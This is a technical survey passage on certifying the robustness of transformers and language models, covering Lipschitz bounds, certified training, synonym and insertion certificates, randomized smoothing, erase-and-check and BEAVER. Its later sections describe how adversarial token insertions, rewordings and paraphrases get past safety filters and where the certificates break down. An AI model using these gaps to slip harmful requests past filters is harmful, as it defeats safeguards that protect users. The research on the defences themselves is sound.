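In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) bounded the Lipschitz constants of entire language models. They kept dot-product attention but divided the scores by d instead of √d, removed layer normalization, and divided GELU by its maximum slope, 1.1289. After every training step, they shrank any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen limit.

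They also changed the residual addition. In x + block(x), a block with a constant of 1 can double a change, so twelve such additions can multiply it by 4,096. They used a weighted average instead,

((N − 1)x + block(x)) / N,

where N is the number of layers. Its constant is at most 1 if the block's is.

The largest models had 145 million parameters and learned to predict the next token of internet text:

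| Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2 |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5 |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5 |
| Ordinary model, no limit | None | 39.4 |

Matching the ordinary model also took four times as much training text. A model with 2 million parameters did better on the easier task of predicting Shakespeare's text, where it reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. It also had a lower loss than a larger unconstrained model, although the larger model may have been poorly tuned.

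A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless for certification, since a margin of 10 would give a radius below 10⁻²⁶³. The bound is this large because attention's constant depends on the size of its inputs. When the weight limit exceeds 1, the worst-case inputs grow from layer to layer, and the layers' constants multiply. The model's real activations stay far below this worst case. Across 393,000 tokens, the largest was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The true constant may therefore be much smaller than the bound, but certification can use a smaller value only if it is proved.

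Even a Lipschitz bound of 10 certifies a prediction only against small changes to the embedding. Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by their root mean square (RMS). With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the difference between two next-token scores can change by up to 316 times the RMS change of all the scores. A margin of 5 between the top two scores would certify the prediction against embedding changes with an RMS of up to 5/(10 × 316) = 0.0016, or 0.16% of the length of an embedding whose RMS is 1.

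Lipschitz-bounded vision models have grown much larger, but without attention. *LipNeXt* (2026) reached a billion parameters by shifting features between neighbouring positions, with an orthogonal matrix before and after the shift. These steps all preserve distances, so each such layer has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. *LipShiFT* (2025) also builds a certifiable vision transformer around shifts. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

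*BlockCert* (2025) had to assume that the blocks of existing language models satisfy a useful Lipschitz bound. It certified local bounds only for selected feed-forward layers of TinyLlama, a small language model.

### Sparsemax and exact worst cases

Sparsemax, a substitute for the softmax that avoids exponentials, subtracts the same threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the resulting weights sum to one. For the scores 1, 0.5 and −1, the threshold is 0.25 and the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The softmax would give 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08.

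Sparsemax is linear as long as the same tokens keep positive weights, so a solver can represent it exactly, using yes-or-no variables for the order of the scores and for which tokens have positive weight. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses this representation to search for the smallest input change that alters a prediction. The products of queries with keys and of weights with values remain as quadratic constraints, so the solver has to handle them by splitting into cases too. Ataei's hardness proofs suggest that these products are the hardest part of attention, and replacing the softmax does not remove them.

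Their transformer had one layer, two heads of width 4 and about 1,600 neurons. It predicted whether a car was about to leave its lane from ten time steps of 14 measurements each, and its normalization omitted the division. Only the last time step could change, but the problem still had about 2,500 yes-or-no variables and 700 quadratic constraints. On five test inputs, the plain encoding averaged 39 minutes, and some searches reached the one-hour limit. Using tighter intervals for sparsemax and searching outwards from the original input in small steps reduced the average to under four minutes.

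Sparsemax didn't reduce accuracy. The transformer classified 98.3% of cases correctly, compared with 98.0% for the same model with softmax and 97.5% for a plain ReLU network of similar size. But the plain network was at least as robust. On 60 inputs, the transformer tolerated larger changes than the plain network in 26 cases and smaller ones in 32, with two ties. Liao and colleagues then trained five networks of each type and tested each on 20 inputs, limiting the sum of the absolute changes to 0.01. The plain networks were robust in all 100 cases and the transformers in 69.

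Because the method is exact, these 31 failures are weaknesses of the models and not false alarms.

### Training on bounds

Ordinary training lowers a loss computed from the model's output on each example, while *certified training* computes the loss from a certified bound on that output. Suppose a two-class classifier has a margin of 2 on an example, but the certified lower bound on that margin over the perturbation set is −3. The usual loss, log(1 + exp(−margin)), is 0.13 for the actual margin and 3.05 for the certified bound. Gradient descent on the certified loss improves the bound, which can make the model more robust, the bound tighter, or both. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) reported that interval bounds, usually very loose, become much tighter on models trained this way.

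Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, trained a transformer to classify film reviews while allowing up to six words to be replaced by synonyms. In the table, "mixed bounds" are computed with intervals for the hidden quantities and back-substitution for the output. The last column gives the best certified result for each model.

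| Training | Accuracy (%) | Correct and certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0 | 38.7 |
| Intervals | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| Mixed bounds | 78.5 | 77.4 |

Certified training doubled the certified share and reduced accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Interval bounds, the loosest method, certified only 0.6% of reviews for the ordinary model, so training changed how well even this method works. The model's normalization again omitted the division.

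### Why looser bounds can train better models

Tighter bounds certify more inputs on a finished model, but training with them often doesn't improve certified robustness. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with different relaxations. Intervals, which give looser bounds, led to 86.8% certified robustness, while CROWN led to 70.2%.

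If one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, a perfect optimiser training with the tighter one would provably certify at least as many inputs, because the best weights for the looser relaxation certify at least as many inputs under the tighter one. When training with a tighter relaxation certifies fewer inputs, gradient descent must therefore be failing to find good weights for it.

One explanation is that CROWN's bound can jump as the weights change. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, give an example with one neuron,

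y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1,

where w is the weight being trained. For any w between −1 and 1, the true minimum of y is 1, and interval arithmetic finds it. CROWN's lower line has slope 0 when w is negative, which also gives 1. When w becomes positive, the slope switches to 1 and the bound becomes w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w crosses zero, although the network's worst case hasn't changed. At w = 0.1, the gradient gives no sign that a better bound lies just below zero.

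Jovanović and colleagues identify a further problem, which also affects relaxations without jumps. Small changes in the weights can affect the loss in complicated ways, so the optimiser gets stuck in poor local minima. Attempts to fix one of these problems often made the other worse or loosened the bounds.

Balauca and colleagues tested the explanations by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which smooths out jumps and shallow minima. They checked every model with the same branch-and-bound verifier, so the results don't come from differences in the final verification method. The table gives the percentage of images correctly classified and certified. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs.

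| Images, largest pixel change | Intervals | DeepPoly | DeepPoly, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2 | 90.0 | 91.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

With smoothing, the tighter bounds gave better results at small perturbations but not at large ones, so jumps and local minima probably explain only part of the paradox. The networks were small and convolutional. DeepPoly was too slow to train the 17-million-parameter network that the leading interval methods use.

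*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports that the best methods still rely on intervals. Many start with the ordinary loss and gradually shift to the certified one. Some train with intervals computed for only part of the perturbation set, which is unsound, and then use a sound verifier for the proof.

It isn't clear that the paradox extends to transformers. In the film-review experiment, mixed bounds gave slightly better average results than intervals over five training runs. Depth may be a more serious obstacle. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) found that interval losses can explode on deeper networks and make training unstable. Interval bounds also loosened very quickly with depth in Shi and colleagues' transformers, so an interval loss would probably grow quickly in those models too.

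### Whether weaker models are worth certifying

These models may be too weak to matter. The language model with a bound of 10 predicts about half as many tokens correctly as the ordinary one, and few developers would accept that loss in a general assistant. *LipNeXt* counters a similar criticism in vision with results that improve as the models grow, but its models don't use attention.

Balauca and colleagues point out that safety-critical systems such as aircraft controllers and embedded medical devices often use very small models, where a few points of accuracy may be worth losing for a proof. This is a better argument for certified training than for certified transformers, because in the lane-departure test the plain network was easier to verify and its accuracy was less than one percentage point below the transformer's.

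The case for a small transformer is stronger for text, for example in a filter that screens messages. The film-review results suggest that the drawbacks could be modest there, but the proof covers only the listed synonyms. It also shows only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so if the filter misses a harmful message, the proof can guarantee that it misses every listed rewording too.

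It is unknown how much these methods would reduce the performance of models as large as current language models. Nobody appears to have trained a language model with more than 145 million parameters under an enforced Lipschitz bound, and Newhouse and colleagues leave open whether training would stay stable at larger sizes. The certified training results for transformers concern small classifiers, so they don't show how much accuracy a text-generating model would lose. It is also unknown whether a tighter calculation could bring the bound of 10²⁶⁴ down to a useful number without retraining the model.

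## Changes to the text: synonyms, inserted tokens and appended strings

Most of the text certificates described so far cover a ball around a word's embedding, but people edit text by replacing, adding and deleting whole words. A ball certificate covers a substitute word only if that word's embedding lies inside the ball. On Shi and colleagues' one-layer Yelp model, the average certified radius for one word was 0.483. A certificate with that radius covers a synonym 0.4 away from the original word, but not one 0.8 away, and it does not cover changing a second word at the same time.

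Enlarging the ball to include a distant synonym doesn't always help, because the ball may then also include an antonym. Embeddings often place words that occur in similar contexts close together, including opposites such as "good" and "bad". If the ball includes an antonym, the label should change somewhere inside it, so a verifier can prove the property only if the model is wrong about the antonym.

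The ball also contains many points that aren't words. Suppose a word and its only synonym differ by 0.1 in each of 256 entries. The distance between them is 0.1 × √256 = 1.6, so a verifier has to prove the property for movements of up to 1.6 in every direction to cover one substitute. The smallest box containing both words is just 0.1 wide in each entry, but only two of its 2²⁵⁶ corners are words.

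### Certificates for lists of synonyms

Listing the allowed replacements for each word defines the specification directly, but the number of possible texts grows quickly with length. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, by Robin Jia and colleagues, allowed each word up to eight replacements, taken from a vector space adjusted to keep antonyms far apart. A language model then removed replacements that made the text much less plausible. Reviews in the standard IMDB film dataset still had a median of 10³¹ variants, and one had 10²⁷¹.

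Jia and colleagues enclosed the vectors of each word's possible replacements in a box and passed intervals through the network. To get tighter boxes, they first applied a learned linear layer and a ReLU to each replacement separately, which loses no precision because the verifier can compute every result directly. They also trained the models on the interval bounds. When an attack chose the substitutions, these models classified 75% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 8% for ordinary models and 35% for models trained on extra examples with substituted words. None of the models was a transformer, although one used a simple form of attention.

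*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) started from the set of weighted averages of altered sentences, which is smaller than a box. This method can also limit how many words change. To allow two changes, it includes sentences in which a single word has moved twice the distance to its substitute. Averaging the sentence whose first word has moved this way with the one whose third word has moved this way gives the sentence in which both words have their ordinary substitutes. The set therefore covers every pair of substitutions, but it also contains points further from the original than any real substitute.

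Intervals did not work on large models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they gave no usable result on BERT, a widely used pretrained transformer, because they grew exponentially with depth. Xu and colleagues certified 77.4% of film reviews against up to six substitutions, but their transformer had only one layer, with a width of 64.

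DeepT, the zonotope verifier, produced the first certificates for transformers on long sequences in which every word may be replaced by any of its synonyms. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* reports a high success rate on sequences for which checking every combination would take 100 to 1,000 times as long. This implies that brute force would have been slow but feasible for these sequences, whereas it would be infeasible for a review with 10³¹ variants.

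The certificate's usefulness depends on how well the listed substitutes preserve meaning. Some methods for choosing substitutes check that a sentence keeps its meaning, but *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) points out that some of these methods compare each new version only with the one before it. After the seventh substitution, for example, they compare the sentence with the version that already contains six, so small shifts in meaning can add up without any single comparison revealing them.

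Lists can also express requirements other than robustness to attacks. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) covers toxicity detection, where someone may deliberately reword a message, and gender bias in salary predictions, where the wording varies naturally. For salary predictions, a list could pair "waiter" with "waitress" and require the predicted salary to stay nearly the same.

### Exact answers for one attention head

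For a single attention head, word lists are easier to handle than boxes. The verifier can run Ataei's exact fixed-query method once for each candidate query word and take the worst result. This takes far fewer calculations than checking every sentence.

A 20-word sentence with nine options for each word, counting the original, has 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, possible versions. But the nine candidates for the query word have only 9 × 19 × 9 = 1,539 attention scores with candidates at the other positions, plus nine with themselves. Layer normalization before the first attention step is not a difficulty either, because the verifier can normalize each candidate's vector exactly.

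This doesn't extend directly to a deep network. After the first attention layer, the vector at each position can depend on all 20 words, so it may have up to 9²⁰ possible values instead of nine. The vectors also stop varying independently. If the fifth word is "film", every vector that depends on it must reflect "film", so the verifier can't combine one position's vector for "film" with another's for "movie". Ataei's method needs this independence because it chooses the best candidate at each position separately. A verifier could instead enclose the possible vectors in boxes or zonotopes, but it would lose precision in the usual ways.

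Even in the first layer, the result is exact only for one head at a time, because two heads may have their worst cases on different sentences.

Substitutions also keep the length of the text fixed. An inserted word moves every later word by one position, which changes all the later vectors because the model adds position information to the embeddings. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) notes that earlier verifiers either required changes that preserve length or worked only on recursive models such as LSTMs. Its method, ARC-Tran, handles more general edits by tracking the position encodings. It builds on the title's equivalence between a one-layer transformer that reads from left to right and a two-layer recurrent network. The models with high certification rates were trained with ARC-Tran.

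### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids relaxations by treating the model as a black box. It runs a classifier on many randomly altered copies of a text and returns the most common label. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, masks some words at random and replaces them with words of similar meaning. The certificate applies only to the *smoothed model*, which is the classifier combined with this voting procedure, and the original model remains as fragile as before.

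The simplest version masks each token independently with probability β. Suppose someone has changed d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the masks hide all of them, and the masked copy could equally have come from the original text. The changes can therefore affect at most a share 1 − βᵈ of the copies. If the correct label has probability p on the original text, then on the changed text it has a probability of at least

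p − (1 − βᵈ).

With two classes, the label is safe while this number stays above 0.5. Let p be 0.98:

| Changed tokens | Guaranteed probability, β = 0.9 | Guaranteed probability, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.51 | none |
| 7 | 0.46 | none |

Masking 90% of the tokens certifies six changes, while masking half of them certifies none. A useful certificate therefore requires a classifier that can still classify a text correctly when most of its words are missing. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) shows that no method can guarantee more if its only information about the model is p. Tighter guarantees would have to use information about the network itself, which smoothing was meant to avoid.

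Running the model on every possible masked copy would take too long, so the verifier estimates p from a sample and uses a lower confidence limit. If all 4,000 sampled copies receive the correct label, p is at least 0.9988 with 99% confidence. The certificate then holds with 99% confidence, whereas a sound verifier never certifies a false property. The smoothed model's label is also estimated from a sample when the model is used, so it can occasionally differ from the certified label.

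*SAFER* (2020) applied smoothing to synonym tables without using any information about the model's structure, so it could be used on large pretrained models. But in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, SAFER's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82% as its robustness increased, because its random replacements connect many unrelated words. That paper's own method, also based on smoothing, certified 90.6% of Yelp reviews and 76.5% of IMDB reviews.

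Deleting tokens at random, instead of masking them, also covers insertions. If the procedure deletes an inserted token, the resulting copy could have come from the original text. With a deletion rate of 0.9, three inserted tokens are all deleted in 0.9³ = 73% of copies. A label with probability 0.98 on the original text therefore still has a probability of at least 0.71 after the insertions.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the deletion rate for longer texts, which can usually lose a larger share of their words and remain recognisable. If the average text has 200 tokens and the basic rate is 0.9, the rule keeps about 20 of them. For a text of 1,000 tokens, it raises the rate to 0.98, which again leaves about 20. On four tasks, including spam detection and film reviews, the average certified radius rose by more than 50% with little or no loss of accuracy.

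They also report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. An increase of that size corresponds to only four or five more substitutions, because in a text of a few hundred tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, each further substitution multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly ten million.

### Erase-and-check

A safety filter labels requests to a language model as harmful or safe. An attacker may try to get a harmful request past the filter by adding tokens. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) defend against this with a procedure called *erase-and-check*, which runs the filter on the prompt and on versions of it with up to d tokens erased. If the filter flags any version, the procedure labels the prompt harmful.

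Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker appends up to d tokens to it. One of the erased versions omits exactly those tokens, leaving P. The procedure therefore flags the longer prompt too, whatever the added tokens are. The proof doesn't depend on how the filter works, so it holds for a transformer of any size.

The number of versions depends on where the added tokens may go. The table gives this number for a 100-token prompt and includes the unaltered prompt in the count.

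| Position of the added tokens | Growth with length n and limit d | Versions for d = 3 | Versions for d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 4 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | nd | 298 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | nᵈ | 166,751 | 7 × 10²⁰ |

For k separate blocks, the number grows like (nd)ᵏ.

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. These are also the certified detection rates for every d and every position of the added tokens, because the guarantee only requires the filter to flag the clean request. A larger d does make the procedure slower.

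The 100% figure comes from 120 test requests drawn from the same collection as the training examples, and with a sample of that size, a true miss rate of up to about 2.5% is still plausible. The certificate also gives no protection for requests that the filter misses in their original form.

A larger d can cause more harmless prompts to be blocked, because a false alarm on any one version blocks the whole prompt. If each version had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 21 versions would block 19% of harmless prompts, and 1,811 versions would block almost all of them. Erasing words can also make a harmless question look dangerous. For example, erasing the last words of "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" can leave "How do I kill".

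The measured rates were much better than the independent calculation suggests. When the procedure erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. When it erased blocks from anywhere in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster, and its tests stopped at 12 tokens. DistilBERT passed 98.3% with blocks of up to 30 tokens, taking 0.30 seconds per prompt. DistilBERT's training data included shortened versions of harmless prompts, which probably explains the difference.

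For scattered tokens, computing time was the main obstacle. With DistilBERT, checking a harmless prompt took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six. ChatGPT generated the harmless prompts for the experiment, so the false-alarm rates may be higher on real users' prompts, which are longer and more varied.

Checking only a random 30% of the versions detected more than 90% of prompts altered by one known attack, taking under 0.03 seconds per prompt. But this faster variant has no certificate, because it may skip the one version that matches the original request.

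### Smoothed safety filters

Erase-and-check covers only added tokens. If an attacker also changes one word of the original request, no erased version matches the original and the guarantee no longer applies. Smoothing can cover replaced words, and Chen and colleagues used it to certify safety filters built from four language models. On 50 requests from AdvBench, the filter based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. Each certificate used a million noisy copies and holds with 99% confidence.

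Even this small radius depends on an extremely cautious filter, which flags a prompt if at least 46 in a million noisy copies look harmful. The procedure altered each token with probability 0.1. With masking, the largest share of harmful-looking copies the formula can guarantee after d changed tokens is therefore 0.1ᵈ, even if every copy of the original looks harmful. This stays above the threshold for four changed tokens but not for five. When they raised the threshold to 10% of copies, the average radius in their tests fell to zero. They set the low threshold using harmless prompts from one benchmark, and they say this does not give an independent estimate of how often the filter would raise false alarms in general use.

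A larger radius wouldn't necessarily be better. If replacing two words can make a harmful request harmless, an ideal filter should change its answer after them. Chen and colleagues estimate from their own annotations that the largest radius consistent with the meaning of the requests averages 2.12 tokens, barely more than the 2.02 they certified. The gap was wider for longer prompts. When they repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.6, while the filter based on Llama 3 reached at most 6.84. Most of this gap arises because the noise is applied to all tokens alike and often removes the words that reveal the harmful intent.

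The same problem affects guarantees about appended text. Erase-and-check with unlimited d would flag a harmful request whatever follows it, even a sentence explaining that it is an example for a lesson on online safety. Chen and colleagues warn that an infinite certified radius can be misleading for this reason.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, try to reduce the loss of accuracy by training the model on texts with missing tokens. Their method makes copies of the prompt, leaving a fixed part intact and randomly removing tokens from the rest, so the guarantee covers changes only to the second part. If it keeps 10 of 100 tokens, three changed tokens are all removed in 73% of copies. On Llama 3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on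 harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter individual characters. The 1.2% applies only to the attacks tested, while the guarantee covers every attack that changes up to a limited number of tokens.

### Paraphrase

None of these guarantees covers paraphrase in general. "The film was good" and "I enjoyed this movie" mean nearly the same thing but share no words. Replacing single words with synonyms from a list can't turn one into the other. Erase-and-check doesn't apply because the original words are gone, and the rewrite takes more edits than the two-token radius that smoothing certified for the GPT-4o filter.

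Small edits can also reverse a sentence's meaning. Inserting "not" turns "The film was good" into "The film was not good". If a sentiment classifier is certified to keep its correct label for the first sentence after any single insertion, it must get the second sentence wrong. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues acknowledge that the number of edits is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning.

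A proof about all paraphrases of a request needs a mathematical description of which texts are paraphrases. Nobody has one, and a tighter verifier wouldn't provide it. A developer can list paraphrases and run the model on each, which checks the model's behavior on those texts without any relaxation, but the next user may phrase the request in a way that isn't on the list.

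## Bounds on what a language model outputs, and proofs about each output

When the only allowed input is one exact prompt, the verifier needs none of the relaxations described so far. It runs the model and reads off the probability of every possible next token, exact up to rounding. Verification is still difficult because the model can write an enormous number of different responses to that prompt, and somebody has to define which of them are acceptable.

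### Rules that a program can check

A verifier can prove a rule about the output only if a program can decide whether a given response obeys it. Some requirements translate directly into such a program, while others need a substitute:

| Requirement | What the program checks | What a proof would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No email address from a given list | Exact string match | The same address with "at" spelled out |
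| Valid JSON, a common data format | Grammar | Wrong values in the right fields |
| A refusal is the likeliest way to begin | Margin between next-token scores | Everything after the first token |
| Harmless | A toxicity classifier's score stays below 0.5 | Harm that the classifier doesn't recognise |
| Honest | Answers match an answer key | Questions outside the key, and false statements the model has learned as true |

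For the last two requirements, the program checks a proxy, so the proof covers only that proxy. For example, a polite, accurate recipe for a poison could get a toxicity score near zero.

### Adding up the probabilities of responses

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to one prompt obeys such a rule. The verifier builds a tree of partial responses. Each run of the model on a partial response, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability that the model generates the branch's exact text.

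Take a model with three tokens: "ok", "key" and a marker that ends the response. The rule forbids "key". The first token is "ok" with probability 0.7, "key" with probability 0.1 and the end marker with probability 0.2. After any "ok", the probabilities are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, in the same order.

The first forward pass settles two of the three branches. The empty response has probability 0.2 and obeys the rule. A response that begins with "key" has probability 0.1 and breaks the rule whatever follows. The branch that begins with "ok" is unresolved, so the verifier expands it next:

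| Forward passes | Obeys the rule | Breaks the rule | Unresolved | Bounds on the probability of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.69 to 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.184 | 0.028 | 0.788 to 0.816 |

The verifier computes the lower bound by treating every unresolved response as breaking the rule, and the upper bound by treating every one as obeying it. The true probability in this example is 0.8125. The bounds are valid after every step, so the verifier can stop at any time.

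BEAVER always expands the most probable unresolved branch. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes. This is because a branch's probability can only fall as it grows longer. To resolve every response with a probability above 0.001, any verifier must expand every partial response above that threshold, and BEAVER expands only those.

Sampling responses at random can also give sound bounds if the verifier adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses sampled. But each sample takes one forward pass per token, and repeated responses don't tighten the bounds. In the example, about half of all samples would be the single word "ok".

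### What the bounds showed

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far larger than any transformer that bound propagation can handle. They wrapped requests in system prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, and called a prompt risky if its response had a probability below 0.9 of obeying the rule. The table gives the verdicts for 300 prompts per task. "Open" means that 0.9 lay between the lower and upper bounds.

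| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

On toxic text, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the sampling method did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On insecure code, it proved only 1.2 times as many. Each prompt took about two minutes.

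The threshold for "safe" is lenient here, because a safe prompt may still produce a forbidden response one time in ten. For a rule against something catastrophic, a developer might want a failure probability below one in a million, and the unresolved share would then have to be below one in a million too. BEAVER's settings were far from this, because at each expansion it kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability and counted the rest as unresolved.

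Responses in these two tasks were also short, at most 32 tokens. Suppose two tokens are equally likely at every step of a 32-token response. After 1,023 forward passes, every unexplored branch is ten tokens long and has a probability below 0.001, but no response is complete. If the rule applies only to complete responses, the bounds are still 0 and 1. The method works best when a few responses have most of the probability, and Wadhwa and colleagues name longer responses as the next problem to solve.

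The bounds apply to the model's unmodified probabilities (a temperature of 1), and computing them requires access to those probabilities. A developer can therefore verify its own model, but a customer who sees only the text can't.

Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, which adds far more text than BEAVER can explore. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled chains from two such models and bounded only the answer after each chain. When the code drafted in the chain was secure by the detector's rules, the final answer was still provably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. When the chain decided to refuse a toxic request, the answer was still provably risky in only 5.8% and 3.0% of cases. Reading only the chain can therefore miss a violation in the answer, at least for code.

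### From one prompt to a distribution

To certify behavior on many prompts, a researcher can define a distribution of prompts, draw a random sample from it and count the failures, as in an opinion poll. Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and co-authors developed such statistical certificates for bias and knowledge comprehension. If 300 randomly drawn prompts produce no failure, the failure rate over the whole distribution is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure.

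Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two methods. They draw 300 prompts, use BEAVER on each, and compute a confidence interval from the number proved risky. In the privacy test, a prompt is risky if the model reveals an email address from a leaked collection with a probability above 10%. For every model tested, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy distribution are risky, with 95% confidence. For insecure code, the lower bound on the share of risky prompts is 46% for Llama-3.3-70B and at least 27% for the other four models. For toxic text, it is 14% for Qwen3-4B, 26% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and between 83% and 90% for the other three. Raising the confidence to 99% lowers these bounds by one or two percentage points.

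These figures are lower bounds on risk, because open prompts count as not risky. Qwen3-4B had 54 risky and 104 open prompts on toxic text, so the number of risky prompts in that sample is between 54 and 158. The result is good evidence that a model is unsafe on these prompts, but much weaker evidence that it is safe.

The choice of distribution matters even more. Wadhwa and colleagues paired each of 32 to 50 requests per task with 100 to 200 hostile system prompts, and the certificate covers only those combinations. Users' ordinary questions follow a different distribution. An attacker searches for the worst prompt instead of drawing prompts at random, and a failure rate of 0.1% over a distribution still leaves failing prompts to find. A statistical certificate therefore lacks the worst-case guarantee that a robustness certificate provides for its set of inputs.

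### Certifying only the last layer

Many developers put a separate classifier in front of a language model to block harmful requests. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, verify only the last step of such a classifier. A transformer first turns the prompt into a vector x, and a small final layer computes the score

sigmoid(w · x + b),

where w and b are learned. The classifier flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

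Because the sigmoid is increasing, the lowest score over a box of vectors occurs where w · x is smallest. Interval arithmetic gives this minimum exactly, because each entry of x appears only once in w · x. The same calculation would work for a linear probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal state.

Choosing what the box should contain is harder. Kezins and colleagues collected 10,000 toxic texts, computed their vectors and drew boxes around them. A proof over such a box can fail even when every harmful prompt used to draw it scores above the threshold. For example, if the score is sigmoid(2x₁ − x₂), two harmful prompts with the vectors (0.5, 0) and (1, 1.8) score 0.73 and 0.55, so a threshold of 0.5 catches both. But the smallest upright box around them also contains (0.5, 1.8), which scores 0.31, so the proof fails. The box doesn't preserve the relationship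 between x₁ and x₂, just as intervals don't inside a network.

Rotating the box to follow the data helps, and for two points it removes the problem. Kezins and colleagues tested rotated boxes, and also many small boxes around clusters, on three classifiers they trained (based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B). For all three, every configuration still contained a vector that the classifier would let through, even when they lowered the threshold far enough to catch every harmful text in their evaluation set.

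They call these vectors safety holes, which seems too strong because they can't turn such a vector back into text, and possibly no text produces it. The result proves that the boxes can't be certified, but not that a harmful prompt gets through. Even a successful proof would have covered few new toxic texts for the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. A single box around the known toxic texts contained only 23% of new ones, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28%.

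Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with Gaussian distributions fitted to the vectors. The quantity w · x + b then follows a normal distribution, so the probability of a missed detection has a simple formula. For example, with a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags 97.7% of the distribution. At the threshold that best balanced misses against false alarms, the certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These numbers hold only if harmful texts follow the fitted distribution, and an attacker would look for texts that don't.

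The proof is easy because it leaves out the transformer. The safeNLP benchmark in the verification competition also leaves it out, but uses a ReLU classifier instead of the single layer. To extend either proof to text, a verifier would have to show that the transformer maps every harmful text into the certified region. That requires bounds through the whole transformer and a definition of harmful text. Erase-and-check avoids the need for bounds by running the filter on shortened copies of the prompt, but it still depends on how the filter classifies the original request.

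### Making the output obey

A developer can also enforce a rule while the model generates text. In *constrained decoding*, a program removes every token that would break the rule and rescales the remaining probabilities before sampling the next token. In the three-token example, removing "key" at the first step leaves "ok" with a probability of 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 and the end marker with 0.22. If the program does this at every step, "key" cannot appear, whatever the transformer computes.

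For a format such as JSON, the program keeps track of which tokens can still lead to a valid text. The response is then guaranteed to be valid unless it reaches its length limit before the last bracket closes. But a valid form guarantees little about the content, and a model that can't write a forbidden word may describe the same thing in other words. The constraint is also separate software, and as Wadhwa and colleagues point out, anyone who downloads an open model's weights can run the model without it.

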